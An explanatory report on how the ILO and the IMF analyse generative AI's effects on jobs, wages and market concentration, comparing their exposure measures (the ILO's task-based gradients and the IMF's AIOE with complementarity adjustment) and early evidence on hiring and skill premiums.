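# AI, jobs and market concentration in the analyses of the ILO and the IMF

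## The ILO, the IMF and the economic terms they use

Artificial intelligence may raise economic output. The extra income would go to workers as pay, to the firms that use AI, to the firms that sell it, or to customers through lower prices. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have published on that division since 2023, and both warn that a small number of companies control the core technology. Their work on jobs and their work on markets therefore address the same question of who receives the extra income and whether it matters that few firms supply the technology.

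Jobs and market concentration belong in the same analysis because concentration affects who gains when AI does work that people were paid to do. For example, an insurer might pay its clerks 10 dollars to process a claim, while an AI system could do the same work at a running cost of 4 dollars, a saving of 6 dollars. If several developers sell equally good systems, competition holds the price near 4 dollars, and the insurer keeps the saving until rival insurers adopt the same tool and cut their premiums. If only one developer has a usable system, it can charge almost 10 dollars and take nearly all of the saving. What happens to the clerks depends on whether the insurer has other tasks for them and on what other employers would pay.

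### Two organisations with different mandates

The ILO is the United Nations agency for labour. It was founded in 1919, is based in Geneva and has 187 member states. Unlike other UN agencies, it gives employers and trade unions a vote alongside governments. Governments hold 28 of the 56 full seats on its Governing Body, and employers and workers hold 14 each. Delegates from all three groups also meet every year at the International Labour Conference, which adopts international labour standards.

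The ILO's mandate reaches beyond labour law. In June 2008 the International Labour Conference unanimously adopted the Declaration on Social Justice for a Fair Globalization (text in Wetland and Mahiga, 2008, *Letter dated 21 October 2008 from the Permanent Representatives*). The Declaration restates the ILO's task of judging international economic and financial policies by whether they serve social justice, and lists among its objectives wage policies that ensure "a just share of the fruits of progress to all". The ILO therefore has a constitutional reason to ask how the gains from a new technology are divided.

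The IMF works for finance ministries and central banks. Forty-four countries founded it in 1944. It now has 191 members and can lend about $1 trillion to those in financial difficulty. It also monitors every member's economy, a task it calls surveillance, and trains officials. Each country appoints one member of the Board of Governors, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and a 25-member Executive Board oversees daily work. Unions and employers have no seats on either board.

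Before the IMF takes up a social question, its staff generally have to show that the question is "macrocritical", meaning that it can affect a country's growth or stability. The IMF's 2021 review of its surveillance classed social inequality as macrocritical. Its evaluation office has since found that staff applied the idea inconsistently, as the campaign group Bretton Woods Project (2026) reported in *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance*. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) now applies the same label to AI, describing it as a "macro-critical transition" rather than a standard technology shock. The IMF also scheduled a new surveillance review for 2026, and the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) names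 AI among the emerging policy areas for which the IMF must set priorities.

Each organisation's choice of topics reflects its mandate. *A moment of choice* (2026), a report by the ILO's Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, gives as much room to job quality (working time, work intensity, surveillance, autonomy, health and safety) as to the number of jobs. The IMF economists Barhoumi and colleagues cover growth, tax revenue, interest rates, capital flows and bank losses in their report on the workshop. Both organisations discuss concentration but focus on different consequences. Houngbo treats it mainly as a reason why small enterprises and poorer countries may miss the gains. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's Managing Director, treats it mainly as a danger to financial stability. National competition authorities and the European Commission can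 block mergers and fine companies for abusing their market position, but the ILO and the IMF cannot.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also contribute to this literature. The BIS, in Basel, belongs to the world's central banks, and its economists study money and the financial system. The OECD, in Paris, compares the policies of its mostly high-income members and brings their competition authorities together.

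### Which documents commit the institution

Press reports often attribute a finding to "the IMF" or "the ILO" when a few economists wrote it. Most of the two institutions' research on AI appears in series with a disclaimer that the views expressed are not necessarily those of the institution.

Texts that the International Labour Conference adopts, such as the 2008 Declaration, commit the ILO. Conventions go further and bind the states that ratify them. The Director-General's report has a lower standing, even though Houngbo submits it to the same Conference. It uses the first person throughout, and its opening pages state that the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect the ILO's policies. The ILO's governments, employers and workers have not voted on those views.

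The IMF's flagship reports come closest to an institutional view. The best known is the *World Economic Outlook*, which staff publish twice a year alongside the *Global Financial Stability Report* and the *Fiscal Monitor*. Executive Directors discuss a draft and comment on it, but according to the preface to the IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the estimates and policy views are those of IMF staff and should not be attributed to the Directors or their governments. The Directors' own views appear in a separate statement by the Chair. In April 2026 they "broadly agreed" with the staff's assessment of the outlook, risks and policy priorities, according to the IMF (2026).

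The other IMF series rank below the flagships:

- A staff discussion note presents policy research by individual staff members. The IMF's *Staff Discussion Notes* page gives their purpose as eliciting comment and furthering debate.
- A working paper is research in progress, often technical, which authors circulate before a journal accepts it. The ILO has a series of the same kind. In both organisations the authors answer for the content.
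- An IMF Note is a short analysis for policymakers. The IMF states that the views in it belong to the authors and not necessarily to the IMF, its Board or its management.
- A blog post by the Managing Director shows what the head of the institution considers important. Georgieva leads the staff and chairs the Executive Board, so a post has political weight, but the Board does not adopt it.

The paper by Barhoumi and colleagues is unusual for an IMF Note because it summarises a workshop, held on 10–11 December 2025. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts took part in its scenario exercise, under a rule that let them repeat what others said but not name them. Many sentences in the note begin with "participants emphasized" or "participants noted", so readers cannot tell whether a point came from an IMF economist, an academic or an employee of an AI company, or how many participants agreed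 with it. The note is good evidence of which risks IMF staff take seriously, but weaker evidence that those risks are real.

Findings also gain authority as they move between documents. A staff discussion note of January 2024 estimated how many jobs AI could affect. In October 2026 Georgieva cited the estimate simply as IMF research, although neither the number nor the method had changed.

### The main publications, 2023 to 2026

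The dates below cover the works that recur most often in the two organisations' own references.

- **2023.** The ILO published its first global working paper on generative AI and jobs in August. An IMF working paper comparing countries' exposure to AI followed in October.
- **2024.** Cazzaniga and colleagues issued the IMF staff discussion note *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in January. A second note, by Brollo and colleagues, dealt with fiscal policy. The ILO and the World Bank published a joint paper on Latin America, and the October *Global Financial Stability Report* included a chapter on AI in capital markets.
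- **2025.** Gmyrek and colleagues revised the ILO's global index of exposure. Cerutti and colleagues published an IMF working paper on gaps between countries. Houngbo raised market concentration in that year's report to the Conference. The IMF's magazine carried an interview with the economist Simon Johnson on "winner-take-all" technology in June and an article by Carl Benedikt Frey on centralisation in September.
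- **January to June 2026.** Jaumotte and colleagues opened the year with a staff discussion note on skills. The IMF's workshop note and *World Economic Outlook* both came out in April. Houngbo presented *A moment of choice* to the 114th Conference in Geneva.
- **July to October 2026.** The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) put technology in its title, next to war. Georgieva's post appeared on 15 October, the date of a new IMF regional outlook for Asia and the Pacific.

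### Concentration, market power, markups and rents

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for most of the sales in a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, one squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squared shares add up to 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten firms with 10 per cent each give 10 × 100 = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight. If the two smallest of the four firms merged, their joint share of 30 per cent would add 900 instead of 500, and the index would rise to 3,400. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

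Market power, by contrast, is a firm's ability to keep its price above cost without losing its customers, or to pay workers less than the value of what they produce without losing them. Economists often measure power over prices with the markup, the ratio of a product's price to its marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. A product that sells for 12 dollars and has a marginal cost of 10 dollars has a markup of 1.2.

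Concentration and market power often go together, but an index of 3,000 does not prove that prices are high. Two firms that sell near-identical products can undercut each other until the markup almost disappears, and the threat of a new entrant can keep even a single seller's prices down. An efficient firm may also win a large share by charging less, so that concentration rises while prices fall. Firms can also have market power without high concentration. Fifty software suppliers may share a market evenly, yet each can overcharge existing customers if moving their data to a rival would cost more than the overcharge. The index also depends on how the analyst defines the market, because a firm's share may be very different in "AI chatbots", "office software" and "all business software".

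The two ideas are easily confused in discussions of AI. Barhoumi and colleagues state that economies of scale in the most advanced models raise barriers to entry and market power, and illustrate the point with a chart of AI companies' revenue. Revenue measures how much a company sells but does not measure the gap between its prices and its costs. The same note reports that the price of using certain advanced models has fallen by more than 99 per cent. This fits poorly with a simple account of monopoly pricing but does not refute it, because markups would have risen if costs fell faster than prices.

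A high markup does not always mean a high profit. Suppose a developer spends $900 million to train a model, then sells 100 million subscriptions at $10 each with a marginal cost of $1, a markup of 10. Its $1 billion in revenue covers the training and $100 million in running costs, leaving no profit. Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a firm, worker or asset in its present use, and this developer earns none. If it could charge $15 without losing customers, the additional $500 million would be rent. Workers can also earn rents, for instance when a rare skill or a strong union raises their pay above what would keep them in the job.

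In the executive summary of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF warns that stronger competition could lower the markups investors expect from AI, and that investment and share prices could then drop even if the productivity gains arrive.

The last term, the labour income share, is the part of total income that goes to people for their work, including the self-employed. Statisticians have to estimate the labour income of the self-employed, because a shopkeeper's earnings combine pay for work with a return on the shop. The share can fall without wages falling. If total income grows from 100 to 110 and labour income from 60 to 63, workers earn 5 per cent more, but their share falls from 60 to about 57 per cent. Higher markups and the replacement of workers by machines are two possible causes of such a fall.

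### Developers and adopters

AI developers build and sell AI, and AI adopters use it to produce something else, such as insurance, cars or legal advice. Concentration can increase in either group without increasing in the other. For example, three developers might supply a cheap system to thousands of competing accountants, leaving the accountancy market as open as before. Alternatively, dozens of developers might compete to sell systems that only the largest banks have the data and staff to use.

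Houngbo discusses both the firms that adopt AI and the firms that develop it. The ILO report argues that adopters with more data, capital and technical skill can expand their use of AI faster, which may widen productivity gaps and put small enterprises at a disadvantage. It also argues that the high cost of computing infrastructure, data and research keeps new developers out of the market. The remedies differ because cheaper finance and training might help a small adopter but would do little for a start-up that needs billions of dollars' worth of specialised chips.

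The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page states that the concentration of AI development in a few companies and countries can increase industry concentration and tilt technology towards automation. Testing this causal claim requires separate data on companies that develop AI and companies that use it. These data are hard to obtain because several of the largest companies do both. Microsoft and Google sell AI to other businesses and also build it into their own office software and search engines, where its contribution to sales is hard to isolate.

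## How the two organisations measure which jobs AI could affect

Few firms report which work AI has taken over from their staff, so the ILO and the IMF start from occupations. Their researchers identify what people in an occupation do, judge how much of it AI could technically perform or assist, and count its workers. That count measures exposure. It does not consider whether an employer would find the technology worth buying, and neither organisation treats it as a forecast of job losses.

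The UN News headline *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) is less careful than the ILO estimate it refers to. The ILO estimated that one in four jobs worldwide is potentially exposed to generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content. UN News added in the same headline that the real risk was transformation, not replacement.

### From 30,000 tasks to four gradients

The ILO built its current index with NASK, Poland's National Research Institute, and published it in May 2025 as Working Paper 140. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes the method and applies it to 135 countries. Paweł Gmyrek, an ILO researcher, is the lead author of both papers.

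The ILO's index starts from Poland's national classification of occupations, which contains nearly 30,000 tasks. Each occupation in it corresponds to one in the ILO's international classification, ISCO-08. The team surveyed 1,640 workers from all the main occupational groups on how far generative AI could carry out such tasks. Harrington, in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, puts the number of human assessments at more than 50,000. International experts then discussed the results in several rounds, according to a summary by Aix-Marseille Université. These were Delphi-style rounds, in which participants give a judgement, see what the others thought and revise their own.

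When workers and experts disagreed about the same role, the team used several AI models as "impartial arbiters", a phrase quoted in the European University Institute's summary, *ILO Working Paper*. The team also used the models to extend the survey answers to tasks that nobody had rated. It used all this material to build an AI assistant that predicts a score for each task in the ISCO-08 documentation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which uses the data to compare national economies, counts 3,265 task scores for 427 of the 436 detailed occupations, or seven to eight tasks each.

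A task scores 0 if generative AI cannot perform it and 1 if AI can perform it entirely, as eTrade for all, a United Nations-led partnership on digital trade, explains beside a chart of the results. The ILO then calculates two numbers for each occupation. The mean, μ, is the average of its task scores. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the scores are spread around that average:

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

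σ = √{[(x₁ − μ)² + (x₂ − μ)² + … + (xₙ − μ)²] / n}

A hypothetical claims clerk has five tasks. Entering data from claim forms scores 0.8, writing standard letters 0.8, checking forms for gaps 0.7, answering customers' questions 0.6 and preparing payments 0.6. The mean is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70. Four scores are 0.1 from the mean and one equals it, so the standard deviation is √(0.04 / 5), or about 0.09. A high mean with a small spread is characteristic of Gradient 4, the highest level of exposure, because AI could do a large part of almost every task.

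A hypothetical shop manager has more varied work. Stock reports score 0.8 and routine email 0.7, but supervising staff and calming angry customers score 0.2 each, and arranging displays scores 0.1. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. This modest mean and wide spread fit the profile of Gradient 1. AI could write the reports, but most of the manager's job would remain.

Gradients 2 and 3 lie between these profiles. The mean rises and automation becomes more likely with each gradient. The ILO also has two categories below Gradient 1, "minimal exposure" and "not exposed", which it leaves out of its headline count. Gmyrek and colleagues treat Gradients 1 and 2 as leaning towards augmentation, in which AI assists the worker, and Gradients 3 and 4 as carrying a higher risk of automation. Shop sales assistants and many drivers are in Gradients 1 or 2. Accountants, software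 developers and economists are in Gradient 3, and clerks are the group most heavily represented across Gradients 3 and 4.

Gmyrek and colleagues cite US research that gives some support to using the spread. Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but increased with the spread of that exposure.

The ILO's first index, from 2023, was simpler and relied mainly on one AI model, GPT-4. According to AMRO (2024), the research office that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, GPT-4 scored the tasks in ISCO-08, and the researchers used the mean and standard deviation of the scores to sort jobs into those with automation potential and those with augmentation potential. Jobs that fitted neither description went into a category called the "big unknown". The 2025 version added the Polish tasks and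 the worker survey, and gave experts a larger role. It also replaced the two-way split with gradients, so jobs in the middle have their own level.

### The ILO's estimates for the world and South-East Asia

About 25 per cent of the world's workers are in Gradients 1 to 4, but only 3.3 per cent are in Gradient 4. *Generative AI and Jobs*, a summary on the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, also gives the 3.3 per cent figure.

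Exposure rises with national income because richer countries employ more people in offices. The ILO's 2025 estimates put exposure at 11 per cent of employment in low-income countries, 20 per cent in lower-middle-income countries, 25 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 34 per cent in high-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues found a much smaller difference among university graduates, with exposure of 32.5 per cent in low-income countries and 37.7 per cent in high-income countries.

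The figures for poor countries are uncertain. When Gmyrek and colleagues applied the same occupational scores to a different set of employment data, the low-income share rose from 11 to about 15 per cent, while the high-income share fell slightly to 32. Many countries do not publish detailed occupational data, so the researchers used averages from a "donor" country with a similar income, population, region, level of internet use and mix of broad occupations.

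Clerical work also accounts for much of the gap in exposure between women and men. Worldwide, 4.7 per cent of employed women and 2.4 per cent of employed men are in Gradient 4, according to Aix-Marseille Université. In high-income countries the shares are 9.6 and 3.5 per cent. *AI Could Change The Job Market Forever* (International Business Times, 2026) was still reporting this contrast in October 2026. The relative gap is narrower when Gradient 3 is included. Gmyrek and colleagues put about 17 per cent of women and 11 per cent of men in high-income countries in Gradients 3 and 4.

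The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (July 2026) puts nearly 80 million workers in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, or 22.9 per cent of the region's employment, in Gradients 1 to 4. Most are in the lower two, with 9.1 per cent of employment in Gradient 1 and 8.2 per cent in Gradient 2. Gradient 3 has 2.2 per cent. Gradient 4 has 11.7 million people, or 3.3 per cent of employment, the same share as worldwide. About 67 per cent of workers have no identified exposure.

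Exposure varies widely around the regional average. In Singapore, where almost two-thirds of employed residents are professionals, managers, executives or technicians, 42.2 per cent of workers are exposed. The Philippines follows with 28.1 per cent, partly because of its outsourcing industry, which handles customer service and office work for foreign firms. Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand are all close to 21 per cent. Women are again about twice as likely as men to be in Gradient 4 (4.8 against 2.3 per cent), and in Thailand and the Philippines they are three to four times as likely. Young and older workers differ little.

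Exposed jobs in the region are often good ones. In Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Viet Nam, employees in Gradient 3 earned notably more per hour than those with minimal or no exposure. If AI assists these employees, its benefits will go first to people who are already well paid. If it replaces them, these countries will lose some of their best jobs.

Some of the survey data are old, dating from 2017 for Laos and 2020 for Myanmar. The ILO had no suitable data for Malaysia and did not account for differences in digital infrastructure. Christian Viegelahn, the lead author, argued in the ILO's *AI may affect nearly 80 million workers in the ASEAN region* that outcomes will depend less on exposure than on how well governments prepare workers and firms.

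### The IMF's exposure and complementarity scores

In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) instead measure how far the abilities each occupation requires overlap with what AI does. They use the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which the American researchers Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021.

Felten and colleagues began with ten applications of AI, among them image recognition and language modelling. They set these against 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm–hand steadiness, from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged how closely each application was related to each ability. An occupation's score is a weighted average:

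AIOE = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₂a₅₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂)

Here a is the overlap between an ability and the AI applications, and w reflects the ability's importance in the occupation and the level the work requires. Suppose there were only two abilities, oral expression with an overlap of 0.9 and arm–hand steadiness with an overlap of 0.1. A telemarketer with weights of 4 and 1 would score (3.6 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74. A bricklayer with weights of 1 and 4 would score (0.9 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.26.

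The AIOE ranks occupations by how much they overlap with AI. A score of 0.74 for telemarketers means that their work overlaps with AI more than bricklaying does, not that AI can do 74 per cent of it. The score also does not show whether AI would assist workers or replace them.

To make that distinction, the IMF adds a score for complementarity, θ, which Pizzinelli and colleagues developed in a 2023 IMF working paper. They built it from two other parts of O*NET, which cover the skills an occupation requires and the social and physical context of the work, including how critical the decisions are and how serious an error would be. They assessed case by case which conditions would make a society unwilling to let AI work unsupervised. Judges, for example, are highly exposed because AI has become good at analysing text, but few societies would let software sentence defendants. Clerks are also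 highly exposed but have much less of this protection.

The two scores combine into a complementarity-adjusted exposure, C-AIOE:

C-AIOE = AIOE × [1 − (θ − θₘᵢₙ)]

θₘᵢₙ is the score of the occupation with the least complementarity. (A bracket is missing from the formula in the IMF note, and the version here follows the explanation printed with it.) With an invented θₘᵢₙ of 0.40, a judge with an AIOE of 0.90 and a θ of 0.80 would have an adjusted exposure of 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. A clerk with 0.85 and 0.45 would have 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. The judge has the higher exposure before the adjustment and the clerk has it afterwards. The IMF's real scores follow the same pattern, with the average for professionals and managers falling sharply and clerical occupations ending up at the top.

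For its headline figures, the IMF uses the two original scores separately and divides occupations at the median of each. Surgeons, lawyers and judges have high exposure and high complementarity, while telemarketers have high exposure but low complementarity. Occupations below the median for exposure, from dishwashers to performers, form a single group because complementarity matters little where AI has few uses.

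Cazzaniga and colleagues then applied the groups to employment data, which came from the ILO. About 40 per cent of workers worldwide are in high-exposure occupations. By country group, the percentages of employment are:

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | All high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 40 |
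| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

In more detailed data for six countries, the exposed share is almost 70 per cent in the United Kingdom, about 60 in the United States, 41 in Brazil and 26 in India. In most of the six, women are more exposed than men, but their exposed jobs are split about equally between high and low complementarity. The IMF analysis therefore points to both greater risks and greater opportunities for women, whereas the ILO's Gradient 4 mainly highlights the risks. Exposed jobs with low complementarity are about equally common among low and high earners, while those with high complementarity are concentrated among high earners.

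### Why the ILO counts a quarter of jobs and the IMF 40 per cent

The ILO and IMF headline figures measure different things, and the gap between them does not reflect a disagreement about how powerful AI has become. In the United States, the ILO's method puts at least 30 per cent of employment in the exposed gradients, while the IMF's puts about 60 per cent in high-exposure occupations. Differences in how the two organisations group countries cannot explain this gap, because it appears within a single country.

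The ILO's measure covers only generative AI, while the AIOE, which the IMF uses, also includes applications such as image recognition. The ILO's measure is based on tasks and the AIOE on abilities. A task such as "write a standard letter" belongs to particular jobs, but almost every office job needs oral comprehension. An occupation can therefore overlap with AI in most of its abilities even if AI could complete few of its tasks.

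The cut-off probably matters most. The ILO places an occupation by the mean and spread of its own task scores, on a scale whose end points have a fixed meaning, so if AI could do nothing, no occupation would be exposed. The IMF uses the median score as its cut-off, which puts half of all occupations in the high-exposure group whatever AI can do. The share of workers worldwide in that group is 40 per cent rather than 50 because the less exposed half of occupations, which includes most farm and manual work, employs more people. If every AIOE score rose by the same amount, the median would rise equally and the share would stay at 40 per cent. Cazzaniga and colleagues state that both of their scores are relative, but they write in their summary that almost 40 per cent of global employment "is exposed to AI", without that qualification.

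Evidence from India supports this explanation. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of caste and generative AI, applied the ILO index, the AIOE and a second US-based measure to 130 occupational groups. The rank correlation between the ILO index and each US-based measure was between 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. The ILO index and the AIOE thus rank jobs similarly by exposure, and much of the difference in the totals comes from the threshold each organisation sets for counting a job as exposed.

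The ILO groups countries by the World Bank's income classes, but the IMF's low-income group is wider and includes Bangladesh, Kenya, Nigeria and Viet Nam, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. Comparing the ILO's 11 per cent for low-income countries with the IMF's 26 per cent therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

The IMF and the ILO disagree about where the risks and opportunities lie. In the IMF's figures, jobs with high exposure and high complementarity are more than three times as common in advanced economies as in low-income countries (27 against 8 per cent), while the riskier jobs, with high exposure but low complementarity, are less than twice as common (33 against 18 per cent). Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO find nearly the reverse: the jobs that AI could assist are spread fairly evenly across countries, while those open to automation are concentrated in rich countries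 and make up less than 3 per cent of employment in low-income ones. Part of the reason is that the IMF puts every exposed job in the riskier group unless its complementarity is above the median, whereas the ILO puts an occupation in Gradient 4 only if its tasks score highly across the board. A finance minister in a poor country could conclude from the IMF table that AI threatens to displace workers and from the ILO results that it could assist them, although a lack of internet access may keep many workers from benefiting.

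### Weaknesses of the scores and the authors' replies

Some exposure measures use AI models to judge what AI can do. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief that reviews the main measures, warns that these models may overestimate their own abilities, that their answers depend on the wording of the prompt, and that they rely on descriptions of jobs rather than observation of the work. Few studies have checked whether different models give the same scores.

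In an ILO press release that eTrade for all carried in 2025, Gmyrek replies that the new index combines AI models with human insight and expert review. This is a substantial improvement on relying mainly on GPT-4, but it does not remove subjectivity because, as the ILO points out in its brief, workers can also misjudge AI out of fear or unfamiliarity. The IMF uses no AI raters, but its approach depends on online workers' opinions about abilities and on its own economists' judgement about which decisions society will reserve for people.

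*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) makes the uncertainty visible by building a British exposure index nine times, with a different AI rater each time, and reporting every estimate for each rater and for all nine together. The raters agreed completely on some rankings, all placing physical strength and physical stamina 43rd and 44th for exposure, at the bottom of the list. Such agreement makes the ranking more stable, though nine models trained on similar text could share the same mistake. The ILO could also publish its global shares as a range across raters.

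A second weakness is the assumption that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. The AIOE describes American jobs, a limitation that Cazzaniga and colleagues list among their caveats. They attribute most of the differences between countries to the mix of occupations. The ILO index no longer depends on American data, but it starts from tasks in Poland, which is also a high-income country. An accountant in Warsaw may analyse accounts on a computer while an accountant in a poorer country fills in ledgers.

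Gmyrek and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of this assumption, using surveys of workers in 46 countries to compare what people in the same occupation do. In developing countries, workers did substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, such as reading and creative thinking, even in occupations that the index classes as highly exposed. The researchers conclude that standard measures, including their own unadjusted one, overstate the effect of generative AI in poorer countries.

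The direction of that result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The survey for poorer countries covers only towns and cities, and on average 38 per cent of respondents did not answer the questions about reading. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore used people's answers about computer use to estimate how much reading and other work they did, assuming that the two are related in the same way in rich and poor countries.

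Job descriptions also contain little information about how people divide their time. The occupation scores in the ILO data are simple averages, so a task that fills half the day counts no more than one that takes ten minutes. If the invented shop manager spends 5 per cent of the week on reports, 5 per cent on email and 30 per cent on each of the other three tasks, a time-weighted mean would be about 0.23 instead of 0.40. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) uses survey data on working time to weight tasks and also adjusts its task scores to match how people use Anthropic's Claude models. These usage data are incomplete, because a worker may do the same task with another company's product.

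Both organisations leave out robots. The ILO index covers only generative AI, and Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores the combination of AI with robotics. This affects most of the world's workers, since about 60 per cent are in the IMF's low-exposure group. For a bricklayer or a farm worker, low exposure means that software alone could do little of the job. The rating does not cover what a machine guided by AI could do.

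The age of the scores is a more pressing problem. The AIOE appeared in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the ILO index dates from May 2025. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) makes the same criticism of a third set of scores, released in 2023 by a team led by OpenAI. That set counts a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It covers American tasks and the models of early 2023. The team stated these limits, but later users often repeat the scores without them. The IMF's 40 per cent figure has also stayed in use, as in Georgieva's post of October 2026.

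*Who Counts as Exposed?* notes that AI systems can now use browsers and other software to carry out multi-step work under human direction. Scoring tasks one at a time may miss this, because a system that can complete a whole claim, from the form to the payment, saves more labour than one that helps with each step separately. Progress could also reduce complementarity. Cazzaniga and colleagues expect the protection some occupations have to change as AI makes fewer errors and social attitudes shift. They suggest, for example, that patients in low-income countries with few doctors might welcome a medical consultation with AI.

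The two methods differ in how well they can track advances in AI. The ILO can rerun its AI assistant with newer models and see whether the exposed share has risen, and Gmyrek calls the method replicable. Updated AIOE scores could change the order of occupations, but as long as the IMF divides them at the median, its headline share cannot show a general increase in AI capability. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) avoids fixed scores by calculating exposure separately for successive stages of AI capability. A version with survey data up to May 2026 compares the changes in exposure between stages with the share of workers in 141 US occupations who use generative AI at work.

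Better scores would still leave out many of the factors that determine whether a job changes. A firm may find that AI costs more than a low-paid clerk. It may also reorganise the work so that a task disappears without AI performing it. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their trade when offices stopped needing typewriters, although nobody had automated the repairs. Effects can also spread to occupations with low scores, since accountants who lose their jobs may compete for work in auditing or compliance. But lower costs can increase demand for a product and for the people who make it.

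For these reasons, the ILO brief recommends using exposure as an early warning, alongside data on employment, wages and AI adoption. The ILO's study of South-East Asia shows why the other data are needed. Workers there use generative AI most in technology-related and knowledge-intensive occupations. Use is comparatively limited in many clerical occupations, even though clerks are among the most exposed workers in the index.

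## What has happened so far to hiring, employment and wages

Hiring has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, above all for people starting their careers, but total employment has not visibly fallen. It is much less certain how much of the weaker hiring is due to AI rather than to higher interest rates, slow growth and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

The IMF's most detailed work on the question is *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a staff discussion note by Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (January 2026). It analyses online job advertisements from Brazil, Denmark, Germany, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and examines which skills employers had begun to ask for, what those jobs paid, and what happened to employment in the places where the skills spread.

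### What counts as a new skill

Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements, supplied the data. Its records begin in 2010 for the US but only in 2020 for Brazil and South Africa. The advertisements mention more than 30,000 skills, from customer service to particular computer programs.

Jaumotte and colleagues classify a skill as new if less than 1 per cent of the US advertisements that list it between 2010 and 2024 appeared in 2010 or 2011. It must also occur in at least 100 US advertisements. Suppose 10,000 advertisements ask for a certain charting program and 40 of them date from the first two years. The early share is 0.4 per cent, so the skill is new. With 600 early advertisements the share would be 6 per cent, and the skill would count as established. (The economists also adjust for changes in the total number of advertisements from year to year.)

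The data tools Power BI and Tableau and Amazon's cloud platform are new by this test, but the programming language Python is not. "New" therefore covers well over a decade of change, much of it unrelated to AI. More than half of the new skills are in information technology, and nearly a third of those are AI skills. Other new skills include social media marketing and telecare in health services.

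About 1 in 10 vacancies in the advanced economies lists at least one new skill, compared with about 1 in 20 in Brazil and South Africa, the two emerging economies in the sample. Online advertisements in those two countries miss most informal and farm work. The economists reweighted the advertisements to match each country's mix of occupations, but this cannot add jobs that employers fill by word of mouth. The figures may also be too low for firms that train their own staff, because these firms can adopt a technology without advertising for someone who knows it.

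AI skills are rarer, appearing in fewer than 1 per cent of US advertisements before 2015 and almost 5 per cent in the first half of 2025. In 2024 about half of the advertisements seeking AI skills asked only for the ability to use AI tools such as ChatGPT, a quarter only for the ability to build AI systems, and the rest for both.

### Pay and jobs where new skills spread

Jaumotte and colleagues estimated the pay premium for a new skill by comparing job advertisements from the same year, county, industry and detailed occupation that listed the same number of skills. Those that listed a new skill offered 3 to 3.4 per cent more pay in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those that listed four or more new skills offered 8.5 per cent more in the United States and 15.1 per cent more in the United Kingdom.

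British employers offered 7.5 to 8 per cent higher pay for AI skills, whether the job involved building AI or using it. In the United States, the premium was above 8 per cent for AI developers but only about 2 per cent for AI users, slightly less than the 2.5 per cent for new skills unrelated to AI.

These premiums probably overstate what a worker would gain by learning the skill. The comparison does not control for the employer, and the same economists found that US firms asking for new skills tend to be larger, more innovative and more productive. Such firms may pay everyone more. The figures are also based on advertised pay, which can differ from what employers end up paying.

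A pay premium for some applicants does not reveal what happens to everyone else in the area. For this the economists used US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and estimated how strongly each was exposed to new skills:

Local exposure = sum over all occupations of (occupation's share of local jobs in 2000 × national growth in its demand for new skills)

Suppose there are only two occupations, and the share of vacancies requiring new skills rises nationally by 8 percentage points for analysts and by 1 point for drivers. A city where half the workers are analysts has an exposure of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points. A town where a tenth are analysts has an exposure of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 points. The measure uses each place's job mix in 2000 so that a later local boom does not affect it.

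The economists then used 2013 vacancies in California and the United Kingdom, where many of the new skills caught on early, to predict how the skills would spread. If Californian insurers wanted a skill in 2013, insurers in Ohio would probably want it later, whatever the state of Ohio's economy. This technique, called instrumental variables, is meant to isolate the part of local demand for skills that local conditions did not cause.

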